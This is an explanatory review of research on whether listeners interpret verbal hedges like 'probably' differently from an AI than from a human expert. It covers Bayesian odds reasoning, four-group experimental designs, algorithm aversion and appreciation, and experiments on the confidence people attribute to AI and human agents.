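# Whether people read the same hedge differently when it comes from an AI than from a human expert

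## What a hedge tells a listener and how a difference in reading is measured

A hedge is a word or phrase that weakens a speaker's commitment to a statement, such as "probably" or "I'm not sure, but". A doctor who tells a patient "This is probably a viral infection" gives a diagnosis and a hint about how far to rely on it. A patient who types the same symptoms into a chatbot may get the same sentence but interpret it differently. The patient may think that doctors say "probably" when they have real doubts and that chatbots say it about everything, or may think the opposite.

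Words for degrees of likelihood, such as "likely" and "almost certain", are called verbal probabilities. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026) notes that AI systems mostly express uncertainty in these words rather than in percentages. People can misread them even when talking to each other. In *Communicating and reasoning with verbal probability expressions*, Collins and Hahn (2018) describe a common belief that speakers and hearers suffer from an "illusion of communication", in which they think they understand each other but do not, though Collins and Hahn question the strength of the evidence for it.

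*We might be wrong* (Collins and Hahn, 2019) discusses a distinction between hedges that soften the claim itself, such as "I suspect that", and hedges that leave the claim standing but add a warning, such as "I might be wrong, but". Speakers also hedge to be polite. A disclaimer differs from a hedge in that it is a standing warning, such as "this is not medical advice". If it appears under every answer a chatbot gives, people can't use it to tell good answers from bad ones.

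### Four meanings of "reading it differently"

If a doctor says an infection is "probably" viral, the *implied probability* is how likely a listener then thinks a viral infection is. The same word can imply different probabilities when different speakers use it. Schuster and Degen, in *I know what you're probably going to say*, had 80 people watch an adult tell a child whether she would get the colour she wanted from a gumball machine that only the adult could see into. Half watched a cautious speaker, who said "might" when 60% of the gumballs were the right colour, and half watched a confident speaker, who said "probably" in the same situation. Everyone then heard their speaker use both words again and spread ten coins over nine machines to show how likely they thought the speaker was to be looking at each one. Both words implied a higher share of gumballs in the right colour when they came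 from the cautious speaker.

*Attributed confidence* is how sure the listener thinks the speaker is. A patient may take "probably" to mean about 70% when a doctor says it and still suspect that this doctor is surer than she lets on. *Epistemic Modality and Coordination under Uncertainty* (2021) explains how what a hedge means can differ from the confidence a listener attributes to the speaker. In its account, a sentence like "It might be raining" is about the weather, not anyone's state of mind, but a listener can infer that the speaker is not confident because a confident speaker would have said "It's raining." To measure attributed confidence alone, researchers have to keep the listener's own knowledge out of the answer. In *Perceptions of Linguistic Uncertainty by Language Models and Humans* (2024), 94 people read sentences in which a named speaker "believes it is likely" (or unlikely,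 or one of a dozen other expressions) that something is so, and gave a number for the speaker's belief. Nobody could verify the statements, so participants had little reason to put in their own opinion.

With a real infection, the patient does have an opinion, and the *listener's own belief* is that opinion after the patient has considered the hedge, the symptoms and everything else. A patient can be certain that the chatbot is 90% sure and still think the chance is 50%.

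*Reliance* is what the patient then does, for example going home without antibiotics. Experiments on advice often measure it with a quantity called weight on advice, which Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, compute as follows:

weight on advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

Someone guesses that a man in a photograph weighs 143 pounds, is advised that he weighs 163, and changes the guess to 152. The guess has moved 9 of the 20 pounds toward the advice, which gives the advice a weight of 0.45, on a scale where 0 means ignoring it and 1 means adopting it fully.

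People's stated confidence in a source can differ from their willingness to rely on it. In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) let people tie a cash bonus to the forecasts of either a statistical model or a human. Participants who had seen the model perform rated their confidence in the two about equally, but most of the time they still tied their bonus to the human's forecasts. A questionnaire about confidence would not have revealed that preference. So when one experiment finds that people read an AI's hedges differently and another finds no difference, it is worth checking first whether both measured the same thing.

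### How a hedge should move belief

A listener who hears a hedge has two things to combine: how often this source tends to be right, and how much its hedging gives away about the times when it is wrong. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, combines them by multiplication. It is simplest in odds, where 80% becomes 4 to 1:

odds(right, after the hedge) = odds(right, before) × P(hedge if right) / P(hedge if wrong)

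"Right" here means that the infection is viral. The odds before the hedge reflect *perceived reliability*, which is how often the listener expects the source to be right on a question like this. The fraction at the end, called a likelihood ratio, reflects how informative the listener thinks the hedge is. If a source hedges its right answers as often as its wrong ones, the fraction equals 1 and the hedge changes nothing. The less often a source hedges its right answers compared with its wrong ones, the more a hedge should lower the listener's confidence in the answer.

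The speaker's identity can therefore affect belief by either route. The following invented numbers hold perceived reliability at 80%, so that only the second route is open. Suppose a patient thinks a human expert hedges 15% of right answers and 60% of wrong ones. The fraction is 0.25, so a hedge lowers the odds that the answer is right from 4:1 to 1:1, and the patient's belief falls to 50%. If the patient thinks an AI hedges out of habit, on 50% of its right answers and 60% of its wrong ones, the fraction is 0.83 and belief falls only to 77%. Another patient might think AI systems hardly ever admit doubt, and hedge 2% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones. The fraction is then 0.1, and an AI's "probably" lowers that patient's belief to 29%.

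The same rule covers plain statements, because the absence of a hedge is evidence as well:

| What the patient assumes about the speaker (invented) | Hedges right / wrong answers | Belief after a plain statement | Belief after a hedge | Cost of the hedge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | 15% / 60% | 89% | 50% | 39 points |
| AI that hedges by habit | 50% / 60% | 83% | 77% | 6 points |
| AI that rarely hedges | 2% / 20% | 83% | 29% | 54 points |

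The listeners in both AI rows are reasonable, but one gives an AI's hedge less weight than an expert's and the other gives it more. Theory alone cannot settle which is right, because the answer depends on what people believe about how AI systems hedge, and finding that out requires data.

There is fair evidence that listeners keep track of such habits, at least in other people. In the gumball experiment, the cautious speaker's "probably" lost some of its force as a warning. Listeners can also follow two speakers at once. In Schuster and Degen's *Speaker-specific adaptation to variable use of uncertainty expressions*, participants watched a cautious speaker and a confident one in the same session and formed separate expectations for each, although the effect was less than half as large as with a single speaker (0.49 standard deviations against 1.26). In MacCoun, Spellman and Tenney's *The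 benefits of knowing what you know (and what you don't)* (2008), people chose between two opposing witnesses to a car accident. Their choices depended on whether a witness had been confident about the right things, and neither confidence nor accuracy alone explained them. *Calibration trumps confidence as a basis for witness credibility* (2007), an earlier pair of experiments, found that a mistake hurt a witness's credibility more when the witness had been confident about it.

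Listeners in all of this work had some record to learn from, but a participant who reads one sentence labelled "AI" has none. Collins and Hahn suggest that people judge a new source's reliability from background information such as stereotypes, and presumably they guess at its hedging habits in the same way. An experiment that gives only a label therefore measures what people assume about AI systems in general, which may differ from what they would conclude after using a particular one for a month.

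A listener's view of a speaker's reliability can change with what the speaker says. Collins, Hahn and colleagues (2018), in *The Bi-directional Relationship between Source Characteristics and Message Content*, gave people claims that were either expected (drink plenty for a severe cough) or unexpected (take valium for it), from sources such as a clinical nurse specialist or a drug addict. A reliable source made a claim more convincing, but an unexpected claim also made its source seem less reliable. So when a speaker hedges a surprising diagnosis, the listener may already be revising their opinion of the speaker.

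### The design that answers the question

To find out whether people read an AI's hedge differently, an experimenter needs four groups. One group reads "This is a viral infection" with a label saying that a doctor wrote it, and another reads "This is probably a viral infection" with the same label. The other two groups read the same two sentences with a label saying that an AI wrote them. The *source label* is what the experimenter tells participants about who produced a statement, whether or not it is true. Keeping the text identical is important because people interpret words like "probably" differently depending on the topic. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025) reviews findings that people take the same expression to mean a higher likelihood for common events than for rare ones and, among equally common events, for those with severe consequences than for those with mild ones.

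The quantity of interest is a difference of differences, which statisticians call an interaction:

interaction = (AI plain − AI hedged) − (expert plain − expert hedged)

Each bracket is the drop, in points, that the hedge causes for one source. If the two drops are equal, the result is zero and the hedge has had the same effect for both. With the invented numbers above, the result for the AI that hedges by habit is 6 − 39 = −33 points, so its hedge causes a much smaller drop than the expert's. For the AI that rarely hedges, the result is 54 − 39 = +15 points.

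Few experiments have all four groups, and those that don't are easy to misread. Suppose people rate an AI ten points below a doctor whatever it says, giving the plain sentence 70% from the AI and 80% from the doctor, and the hedged one 50% and 60%. A researcher who ran only the hedged versions would find a ten-point gap and might well report that people discount an AI's hedges. But the hedge lowers both ratings by twenty points, so the interaction is zero. These participants have a lower opinion of the AI but read its "probably" exactly as they read the doctor's. A researcher who ran only the two AI versions would find the twenty-point drop but couldn't tell whether it would be the same for a doctor.

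Listeners draw conclusions from plain statements too, so the plain sentence needs as much care as the hedged one. *Do claims about certainty make estimates less certain?* (Teigen and Juanchich, 2024) compared plain statements with statements marked as certain, in nine studies with 2,784 participants. In one study, a man in a pub says that a town is 50 miles away, and another says "I am certain" that a different town is 50 miles away. Most participants (58%) thought the man who had not mentioned certainty was more confident. If people expect flat assertion from chatbots and some caution from doctors, then the two sources already differ in the unhedged condition, which is supposed to be neutral.

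### Preferences for the source itself

Many studies have examined whether people favour human or algorithmic judgment, without considering hedges, and they have produced two rival expectations. The first comes from *algorithm aversion*, the tendency to prefer human judgment even when an algorithm's is better. In five studies by Dietvorst and colleagues, participants forecast the success of business students or ranked US states by airline passengers, then chose whether a human's forecasts or a statistical model's would determine their bonus. The model was more accurate in every study. Participants who had seen it perform, and therefore err, were less likely to choose it, and in most comparisons this held even for those who had seen it outperform the human. Seeing the human make larger errors did not make participants significantly less likely to choose the human.

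*Algorithm appreciation* is the opposite tendency. Logg and colleagues gave everyone the same advice and changed only the label. When people estimated a man's weight from a photograph, they gave the advice a weight of 0.45 when they thought it came from an algorithm and 0.30 when they thought it came from other people. The pattern repeated for song rankings and romantic attraction, though 119 researchers had predicted the reverse for attraction. It did not hold for 70 national security professionals, who heavily discounted advice from either source.

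The two findings conflict less than their names suggest. Logg and colleagues point out that participants in the aversion studies who had not yet seen any forecasts either preferred the model or were indifferent, so aversion set in after people saw mistakes. Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela (2025), in *Not all AI is created equal*, pooled 440 results from 76,142 people and found a mean aversion to AI of about a fifth of a standard deviation, falling close to zero in the most recent years. According to MIT Sloan's *Why people favor AI in certain domains but not others*, another meta-analysis, of more than 160 studies, found that people favour AI only where they think it more capable than humans and see no need for personal treatment. Diagnosing skin cancer did not meet both conditions. Someone with a possible viral infection may well start out with a lower opinion of the chatbot than of the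 doctor.

Neither of the two original papers can substitute for a test of hedges, because neither compared hedged advice with plain advice. Their human sources were also rarely experts and were mostly the participants themselves or other ordinary participants. Both papers studied the starting odds in the odds formula.

But the starting point can distort a test of hedges, and the four-group design does not automatically prevent this. If an AI has the same hedging habits as the invented expert (15% and 60%) but a perceived reliability of 60%, belief in the AI falls from 76% after a plain statement to 27% after a hedge. That is nearly ten points further than the expert's fall from 89% to 50%. In percentage points, this difference is an interaction. Yet the listener has treated the two hedges identically, because for both sources the odds after a hedge are the odds after a plain statement divided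 by 8.5. Collins and colleagues make the general point that Bayes' rule produces interactions because it multiplies.

When participants answer in probabilities, a researcher can convert the answers to log odds, which turns the multiplication into addition, and take the difference of differences on that scale. Answers on seven-point trust scales can't be converted this way, so the safest evidence there is a reversal, which no stretching or squeezing of the scale can remove. For example, the AI that hedges by habit scores below the expert after a plain statement (83% to 89%) and above the expert after a hedge (77% to 50%).

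## Experiments that attribute the same uncertain statement to an AI and to a human

Nakamura and Kimura (2026), in *How can AI probabilities be informative?*, came close to the four-group design. They asked 222 university students to judge 23 expressions of the probability that a stock would rise, some in words and some in numbers. A label attributed the expressions to either an AI or an expert, and under both labels the probabilities ranged from moderate to extreme. Such an experiment can show whether the label changes a hedge's effect, as long as the students' answers measure that effect.

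### How informative an uncertain forecast is

The students rated how informative each expression was, which is different from the probability it implied. An investor might learn a lot from hearing that a stock has a 10% or a 90% chance of rising, but almost nothing from hearing that it has a 50% chance.

Nakamura and Kimura explain such ratings with *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, a quantity from information theory that measures how far one set of probabilities lies from another. Here it compares the probability in the message, p, with the probability the listener had in mind beforehand, q, which is the listener's *prior*:

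divergence = p × log₂(p / q) + (1 − p) × log₂((1 − p) / (1 − q))

Suppose a student thinks the stock has a 50% chance of rising and then reads that the chance is 90%. The divergence is 0.9 × log₂(1.8) + 0.1 × log₂(0.2) = 0.76 − 0.23 = 0.53 bits. If the student instead reads that the chance is 50%, the divergence is zero because the student has learned nothing. The table gives the results for two priors.

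| Forecast chance of a rise | Divergence with a prior of 50% | Divergence with a prior of 40% |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.53 bits | 0.33 bits |
| 30% | 0.12 | 0.03 |
| 50% | 0 | 0.03 |
| 70% | 0.12 | 0.27 |
| 90% | 0.53 | 0.79 |

The values in each column form a U, with the lowest point where the forecast equals the prior. The students' ratings had this shape under both labels, with extreme probabilities rated more informative than moderate ones. Keren and Teigen (2001) described a similar preference and attributed it to a search for definitive predictions. An experiment with gambles favours the explanation based on priors. In *How surprising is "1% for winning 1000yen"*, Nakamura (2025) varied the prize to change how likely people thought they were to win, and their ratings of the same probabilities shifted as the theory predicted.

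Nakamura and Kimura inferred the difference between the AI and the expert from a model they fitted to the ratings. According to the model, students who read the AI's forecasts started with a lower prior probability that the stock would rise, and the divergence influenced their ratings less. Nakamura and Kimura interpret this as a more conservative attitude to information from an AI.

The direction of the two fitted differences doesn't settle whether an AI loses more or less than an expert by hedging. That depends on how large the differences are and on which forecast the speaker softens. The AI's weaker influence makes the U shallower, which reduces its loss, but its lower prior can increase the loss. Suppose that ratings are proportional to divergence, that students have a prior of 50% for the expert and 40% for the AI, and that the AI's divergences count for only 0.7 of their full value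 (all invented numbers). An expert who softens a forecast from 90% to 70% then loses 0.41 points of informativeness, and an AI that does the same loses 0.37. If the AI's divergences count for 0.9 instead, it loses 0.48, more than the expert. When the forecast moves from 10% to 30%, the AI loses less than the expert in both cases.

The lower prior could instead reflect a difference in how students interpreted the phrases. They may have given the stock a 50% chance whoever was speaking, but taken "quite possible" to mean a higher probability from an AI than from an expert. A weaker phrase from the AI would then tell them nothing new, so the bottom of its U would move toward the weaker phrases. Fitting a model that assigned each phrase the same probability under both labels would then produce a lower prior for the AI. To distinguish the two explanations, a study would need to ask students what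 number they think each phrase stands for and what chance they gave the stock before reading anything.

The sample was large enough to detect moderate differences but not small ones. If half of the students saw each label, a simple comparison of average ratings would have had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.38 standard deviations.

### Advice that comes with its own uncertainty

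Other researchers have instead measured how much people rely on advice that shows how sure the adviser is. In Vodrahalli, Daneshjou and colleagues' *Do Humans Trust Advice More if it Comes from AI?* (2021), more than 1,100 people across a series of experiments placed a marker on a scale to answer questions such as whether a painting was Renaissance or Baroque. The scale ran from "Definitely" one to "Definitely" the other. Participants then saw an adviser's marker on the same scale and could move their own. A marker close to the Baroque end amounts to "almost certainly Baroque", and one nearer the middle to "probably Baroque".

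Half of the participants thought that the adviser was an AI and half thought that it was human. The researchers gave both groups the same advice, which was the average answer of about 50 earlier participants, sometimes shifted at random. They told everyone that the adviser was 80% accurate.

The label affected how often people changed their answers. For paintings, participants changed 52% of their answers after advice labeled as AI and 46% after advice labeled as human. The gap was about the same when they guessed which city a photograph showed or whether someone earned at least $50,000 a year. When they judged whether a Reddit comment was sarcastic, the gap reversed, with 34% for AI and 40% for human. These differences matched participants' beliefs about whether AI or humans would be better at each task. When people did change an answer, they gave the advice about the same weight under either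 label.

Confident advice was also more likely to change people's answers. An increase of one standard deviation in the adviser's confidence raised the odds of a change by about 24%, although it had little effect on the size of the change. Vodrahalli and colleagues estimated a single effect of confidence for both labels, so their model can't test whether an AI's confidence matters as much as a human's. They have released their data, so someone else could test this, but the comparison would still be with an ordinary person rather than an expert. The only experts in the project were 37 dermatologists who received advice on whether to biopsy a skin lesion, and they changed about 30% of their answers under either label.

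Kagawa, Honda and Nosato (2024), in *Advice Design to Increase the Use of Advice with an Interval*, did include experts as a source. Their participants forecast the monthly number of passengers on the New York subway and then received advice in the form of an interval, such as 130 ± 2. The paper reports two experiments on how people use this kind of advice, with 200 people between them, but in one of those all of the advice came from an "AI". The comparison of sources rests on the other 100 people. Each of them answered 60 questions with advice from an AI, from ten railway employees or from 100 laypeople, in random order. (All three sources were fictitious.)

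The average weight on advice was 0.46 for the railway employees, 0.44 for the AI and 0.35 for the laypeople. Kagawa and colleagues then separated whether participants used the advice from how much they adjusted their answers. Participants used the laypeople's advice 60% of the time and were about nine percentage points more likely to use advice from the AI or the railway employees. When they did use advice, its source made almost no difference to the size of the adjustment. Vodrahalli and colleagues found the same pattern. In a follow-up with another 100 people, the weights were 0.49 for the employees and 0.47 for the AI, again a gap of 0.02.

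For every adviser, the width of the interval was drawn at random for each question, from no margin to ± 56, on quantities that averaged about 520. The data could therefore show whether a wide margin counts against an AI more than against an expert. Kagawa and colleagues accounted for width as a source of variation in the answers but did not test whether its effect depended on the adviser.

Such a test would need care, because a wide interval can reduce reliance for a reason unrelated to how people view the adviser. In the experiment with only AI advice, people tended to keep their forecast when it already fell inside the interval. Someone who guesses 500 has a reason to change their guess after reading 520 ± 2 but not after reading 520 ± 50, even if they trust both forecasts completely. The same should happen with human advisers, so this effect alone wouldn't create an interaction. But it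 makes a drop in reliance after a wide interval poor evidence that people took the interval as an admission of doubt.

### Weak evidence from null results

*Taking Advice from ChatGPT* (Zhang, 2023) directly compared the labels "AI chatbot" and "expert". In April 2023, 118 Berkeley students answered 2,828 multiple-choice questions in 25 subjects and could revise each answer after seeing one from GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model. Zhang had predicted that students would give more weight to advice labeled "AI chatbot", but the label made no significant difference.

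This result is less informative than it sounds. When students received an answer with no explanation, they gave the expert's advice 0.027 less weight than the chatbot's, with a standard error of 0.059. The data are compatible with a difference from 0.14 less weight for the expert to 0.09 more. A difference of 0.14 would be nearly as large as the 0.15 advantage for algorithms that Logg and colleagues found when people guessed how heavy a man was. Zhang calculates that detecting an effect of the observed size would take about four times as many participants. The vague label "expert" may also have affected the result, since it did not specify the person's field.

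Zhang showed some students a written justification with each answer and showed others only the answer. The study did not vary hedges, but this comparison tests whether a change in the message has a different effect under each label. The estimated interaction between justification and label was 0.027, with a standard error of 0.079, so the experiment could have detected only a large one. Zhang also reports that past use of ChatGPT and the adviser's accuracy so far mattered more when the adviser was a chatbot, but these differences between the labels were smaller than their standard errors and could easily be noise.

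Interactions are hard to detect in general. In a design with four separate groups, the number of people needed in each group for an 80% chance of finding an interaction is approximately:

people per group = 31.4 × (standard deviation of answers / size of interaction)²

If the implied probabilities people give have a standard deviation of 20 points, detecting an interaction of 33 points, as in the invented example of an AI that hedges by habit, would take only 12 people per group. Detecting one of 10 points would take about 126 per group, or roughly 500 altogether, and one of 5 points would take about 2,000 altogether. Researchers need fewer people if each person judges many statements, as the students in Japan and the subway forecasters did. Still, an experiment on the scale of Zhang's can rule out a large difference in how people read hedges but will probably miss a modest one.

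An average can also hide differences between listeners. In *Algorithmic appreciation or aversion?*, Schecter, Bogert and Lauharatanahirun (2023) measured how well people tolerate uncertainty and how much they care where it comes from. Across three preregistered tasks with 451 participants, people leaned toward advice from algorithms overall, but both traits helped predict who accepted it. The experiments did not compare hedged and plain advice, but they raise the possibility that an AI's "probably" puts off some listeners and reassures others. If so, an experiment could find an average interaction near zero even though many individuals respond differently to the two sources.

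### Whether listeners ask why an AI chose its words

People might read the same hedge differently when it comes from an AI rather than a human, even if the two are equally reliable. Inferring a speaker's doubt from "It might be raining" only makes sense if the speaker chose the weaker words for a reason, and listeners may be less willing to assume that of an AI.

Mayn, Loy and Demberg (2024), in *Capable but not cooperative?*, gave people the same ambiguous message and attributed it either to ChatGPT or to an adult. According to Das, Demberg and Feit (2026) in *Must AI Spell It Out?*, people who thought it came from ChatGPT relied less on reasoning about what the speaker must have meant, even though they rated ChatGPT's communicative ability highly. If the same holds for hedges, people would read less doubt into an AI's "might" than into a person's. This is a guess, because the message was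 unclear about what the speaker was referring to, rather than about how sure to be.

Das and colleagues also show that people can reason in this way about a machine when doing so helps them. In their experiment, 114 people monitored readings from four simulated drones while a voice assistant warned them of problems. One version of the assistant always gave the full warning, such as "drone 3, battery low". The other shortened this to "battery low" when the listener had reason to expect trouble with drone 3. Participants understood the short warnings almost as reliably as the full ones, and they caught more problems with the assistant that used them. But nobody heard the same warnings from a human, so people might fill in a person's omissions even more readily. The participants had also been briefed on what to expect, and someone who asks a chatbot about an infection may have much less context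 for interpreting its answer.

### Separating the label from perceived reliability

Changing the source label on a statement can also change perceived reliability, which makes even a well-designed experiment hard to interpret. In *Label Over Logic?* (2026), people rated their trust in comments with different source labels. Among those who correctly identified their label, average trust was 3.69 for comments attributed to a human and 2.88 for comments attributed to an AI. Unlabelled comments averaged 2.71, which was not significantly different from the average for AI-labelled comments. The human label seems to have raised trust here, and there is no sign that the AI label lowered it. Without the unlabelled comments, researchers would probably have described the same gap as distrust of AI.

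The label sometimes matters less. In *Understanding Trust Toward Human versus AI-generated Health Information* (2025), people gave health texts an average trust score of 3.80 when they were labeled as human and 3.67 when they were labeled as AI. The actual author made a bigger difference. Texts by a language model scored 3.85, and texts by people scored 3.62. This is a good reason to keep the wording identical, because comparing real AI answers with real human answers would mix the effect of the writing with the effect of the label.

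Perceived reliability can change how much an adviser's confidence matters. Vodrahalli and colleagues repeated the painting task, describing the adviser as 65%, 80% or 95% accurate but keeping the advice the same. Confident advice made people more likely to change their answer in the 65% and 80% groups. In the 95% group, the effect was less than half the size of that in the 65% group and was not statistically significant. This may be because, as Vodrahalli and colleagues suggest, people who already think an adviser is nearly always right pay less attention to how confident each piece of advice is.

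If an experiment finds that hedging reduces an AI's credibility less than an expert's, the reason might be that participants think AI systems hedge out of habit. Or participants might think the AI is more accurate than the expert on this kind of question, and so give its hedges less weight, as they might with any source they thought so accurate. A developer could address a reputation for empty hedging by making the AI hedge more selectively, but that would do little to change a general belief that the AI is nearly always right.

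Telling participants that both sources are equally accurate may not solve the problem, because they may not believe it. Vodrahalli and colleagues told everyone that the adviser was 80% accurate, and people still used the AI's advice more on paintings and the human's more on sarcasm. Researchers can check by asking participants how often they expect each source to be right. This is worth asking separately from which source they prefer, because Himmelstein and Budescu (2023), in *Preference for human or algorithmic forecasting advice*, found that people's preference for one kind of adviser did not predict whether or how they used its advice.

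*Belief Revision in Human-LLM Communication*, by Yuan, Allott and Kissine, describes a study under way at the University of Oslo that varies both the source of an answer and its stated accuracy. In the study, 180 people first judge whether general-knowledge statements are true and say how confident they are. They then see the statements again with two conflicting answers, one from an AI and one from a human, and choose which to agree with. Some participants learn that the AI is more accurate, some learn that the human is, and the rest get no information about accuracy. If people care only about accuracy, they should side with the more accurate source about equally often whether it is the AI or the human. A difference would mean that the label itself has an effect. The participants who get no information about accuracy will show what people assume by default. Yuan and colleagues have completed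 a baseline experiment with 100 people, which they used to choose the 28 statements, but have not yet reported results from the main experiment.

Their design does not vary hedges. To test how people read hedges, it would need plain and hedged versions of each answer and a measure of how likely participants think each answer is to be right. It would also help to give some participants two sources with the same stated accuracy, which none of the three groups has.

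### Who took part and what they had to lose

The direct evidence comes largely from people who had little at stake. The students in Nakamura and Kimura's experiment rated phrases about a stock but did not have to buy it. Zhang's students could win $10 for a top score or enter a draw for $50. Kagawa and colleagues paid each participant about $10 and recruited nobody who worked for a railway. A patient deciding whether to go home without antibiotics has more reason to think about what "probably" means. The patient might notice a difference between an AI and a human speaker that a student ignores, or might ignore the speaker and concentrate on the symptoms.

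Students may also have unusual ideas about AI. Zhang points out that business students at Berkeley probably know more about ChatGPT than the average student, and students who had used it more gave its advice more weight when they knew it came from a chatbot. The study also dates from April 2023, when ChatGPT was less than six months old and many people who read the label "AI chatbot" had little experience to base their expectations on. People who use a chatbot every day in 2026 have had time to form a view of how often it is right and how often it hedges, so Zhang's null result may not apply to them.

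People gave similar weights to an AI (0.44) and to railway employees (0.46), which is decent evidence that an AI label doesn't automatically reduce reliance on uncertain advice, at least for low-stakes forecasts with numerical margins. This result doesn't show how people respond to phrases like "probably" or "I'm not sure, but". Only Nakamura and Kimura tested verbal probabilities under both labels, and their results concern how informative the phrases seemed.

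## Experiments on the confidence people attribute to AI and human agents that express none

Listeners usually have some idea of how sure a speaker is before they hear a word like "probably". Speakers seem more confident when they answer quickly or when the question is easy. If people also assume that an AI is surer of itself than a person, they bring different expectations to an AI's hedge than to an expert's.

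In *Beliefs about accuracy shape confidence attributions to humans and artificial agents*, Colombatto and Fleming (2026) looked for that assumption in seven preregistered experiments, each with 52 to 113 people.

### Watching a robot and a person make the same choices

The 113 participants in Experiment 1 first looked at two squares of black-and-white noise and picked the one that contained a faint striped pattern. The experimenters adjusted the faintness until each participant was right roughly two times in three. Participants then watched a robot and another person do the same task, 88 times each. They saw the agent from behind, facing the two squares, and after a short wait a highlight marked the agent's choice. They then used a slider from 0 to 100 to rate how confident they thought the agent was.

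The same program generated both agents' choices, using the accuracy and response times of one of 20 people who had done the task earlier. Each participant saw the robot and the person follow the same record, so any consistent difference in the ratings had to come from what participants believed about robots and people.

Participants rated the robot's confidence at 54.2 on average and the person's at 45.7. That 8.5-point gap is nearly as large as the one between correct choices (55.3) and wrong ones (44.6). Participants also rated fast choices as more confident than slow ones. An easier pattern raised the rating when the agent chose correctly but lowered it slightly when the agent chose wrongly. People's confidence in their own choices changes in the same way, presumably because they tend to notice when they get an easy one wrong.

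The gap was largest early on, especially for participants who had watched the person first. It shrank as they saw more of the robot's choices but was still there at the end. Participants also rated the robot as more competent than the person (by 0.70 standard deviations) and more trustworthy (by 0.33).

Colombatto and Fleming call this an "illusion of confidence" in AI, but the experiment had no unlabelled agent, so the word "person" may have lowered ratings as much as the word "robot" raised them. It is also unclear what participants meant by a robot's confidence. Someone who thinks robots don't feel doubt might have moved the slider to show how likely the robot was to be right.

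### Changes to the behaviour, the label and the task

Four of the later experiments repeated the comparison with something changed, and three of those four found the gap again.

| Experiment | What participants watched | AI | Person | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Robot and person, both with human-like behaviour | 54.2 | 45.7 | 8.5 |
| 2 | The same, but both with machine-like behaviour | 64.2 | 52.1 | 12.1 |
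| 3 | "Computer algorithm" and person, with no pictures of either | 56.8 | 48.0 | 8.8 |
| 4 | Choosing the country with the larger or smaller population | 63.2 | 59.1 | 4.0 |
| 6 | Naming the emotion on a face | 69.9 | 70.3 | −0.4 (not significant) |

In Experiment 2, the agents' accuracy came from a neural network, and both answered in about a quarter of a second with hardly any variation. Although the "person" behaved like a machine, participants still rated its confidence 12 points below the robot's. Experiment 3 removed the pictures, so only the label distinguished the agents. The gap halved in the general-knowledge task of Experiment 4, where people can check an answer against what they know.

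In Experiment 5, participants made their own choice about the striped pattern, saw what a person or an algorithm had chosen, and could then switch. When the adviser disagreed with them, their odds of switching were about four times as high for the algorithm as for the person. Vodrahalli and colleagues found a much smaller difference for paintings, where the odds were about 1.3 times as high. Participants in Experiment 5 weren't asked how confident the adviser seemed, so the results can't show that they switched because they thought the algorithm was surer. They may have thought it was better at spotting faint patterns.

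In Experiment 6, the agents sorted photographs of faces into six emotions, a task that people may not expect machines to do well. The overall gap disappeared. Participants who watched the algorithm first rated the person higher (73.2 against 68.9), and those who watched the person first rated the algorithm higher (71.0 against 67.4). Colombatto and Fleming suggest that seeing people make odd choices made the algorithm look better by comparison. But ratings in this experiment also rose as participants went along, which could by itself explain why the second agent scored higher.

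### Whether beliefs about accuracy cause the gap

The results so far suggest that people attribute more confidence to an AI where they think it is more accurate. Experiment 7 tested this directly by giving 57 participants a reason to think one computer algorithm was more accurate than another. In the first half, they watched both algorithms make choices and learned after each choice whether it was right. One algorithm was right 79% of the time and the other 54%, which is barely better than guessing. In the second half, both were right 65% of the time, and participants no longer got feedback but rated how confident each algorithm seemed.

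Participants rated the confidence of the algorithm with the better record at 58.9 and that of the other at 55.1. Both agents were algorithms and now behaved the same way, so the difference must have come from their records. This is good evidence that perceived reliability can raise the confidence people attribute to an agent.

Experiment 7 doesn't show that perceived reliability explains the whole gap between AI and human agents, because it had no human agent. The size of its effect also gives some reason to doubt that explanation. A difference of 25 percentage points in accuracy produced a difference of 3.75 points in attributed confidence, or 0.15 for each percentage point. At that rate, people would have to think the algorithm 59 percentage points more accurate than the person to produce the 8.8-point gap in Experiment 3. In a task with two options, the difference between guessing and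 perfect accuracy is only 50 percentage points. The calculation is rough, since a long-held belief about computers may affect attributed confidence more than 44 trials of watching Algorithm A. But it leaves room for another cause, and Colombatto and Fleming think a general tendency to see AI as confident also plays a part. People might, for instance, picture a machine as reasoning logically and a person as relying on intuition.

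Most of this evidence, like Zhang's experiment, dates from ChatGPT's first months. Colombatto and Fleming preregistered the first five experiments between December 2022 and April 2023.

### None of the agents said anything

The experiments involved no chatbot and no written responses. Participants watched an agent pick a square, a country or an emotion, and the agent said nothing, so it never hedged. Some press coverage gives a different impression. According to Euro Security's *When machines seem more credible than humans* (2026), users found responses from systems such as ChatGPT and Gemini more credible than human responses with identical content. The subtitle of HotHardware's *The Confidence Trap* refers to "smooth-talking AI". HotHardware also reports a more useful remark from Colombatto, that people normally signal how confident they are when they give advice and that AI lacks those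 cues.

The experiments measured how confident people assume an AI or human agent is when it doesn't express any confidence. They didn't test how a hedge such as "probably" from the AI affects that assumption.

### Two predictions for a spoken hedge

One possibility is that listeners pull the hedge up toward the confidence they expected. They hear "probably", remember that this is a computer, and conclude that it is surer than it sounds. A simple model of this is a weighted average:

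attributed confidence = w × expected confidence + (1 − w) × face value of the words

As an invented example, suppose listeners expect a confidence of 80 from an AI and 70 from an expert, and take "probably" at a face value of 65. If the expectation has a weight (w) of 0.4 and the face value has the remaining 0.6, listeners read the AI's "probably" as 71 and the expert's as 67.

Alternatively, the hedge may have more force coming from an AI because people expect an AI to always sound sure. When it says "probably", they may conclude that something is badly wrong. The last row of the table adds an invented 13-point penalty for that surprise.

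| Speaker and reading | Expected | After a plain statement | After "probably" | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | 70 | 82 | 67 | 15 |
| AI, hedge pulled up | 80 | 86 | 71 | 15 |
| AI, hedge as a surprise | 80 | 86 | 58 | 28 |

The first prediction produces no interaction in this example. Listeners attribute four points more confidence to the AI than to the expert whether or not the two hedge, and hedging lowers both ratings by 15 points. An interaction appears only if listeners also rely more on their expectations for an AI, perhaps because they suspect that its wording is boilerplate. With w at 0.6 for the AI, hedging lowers its rating by 10 points and the interaction is −5. The second prediction gives an interaction of +13 and a reversal, in which the AI is rated more confident than the expert after a plain statement but less confident after a hedge.

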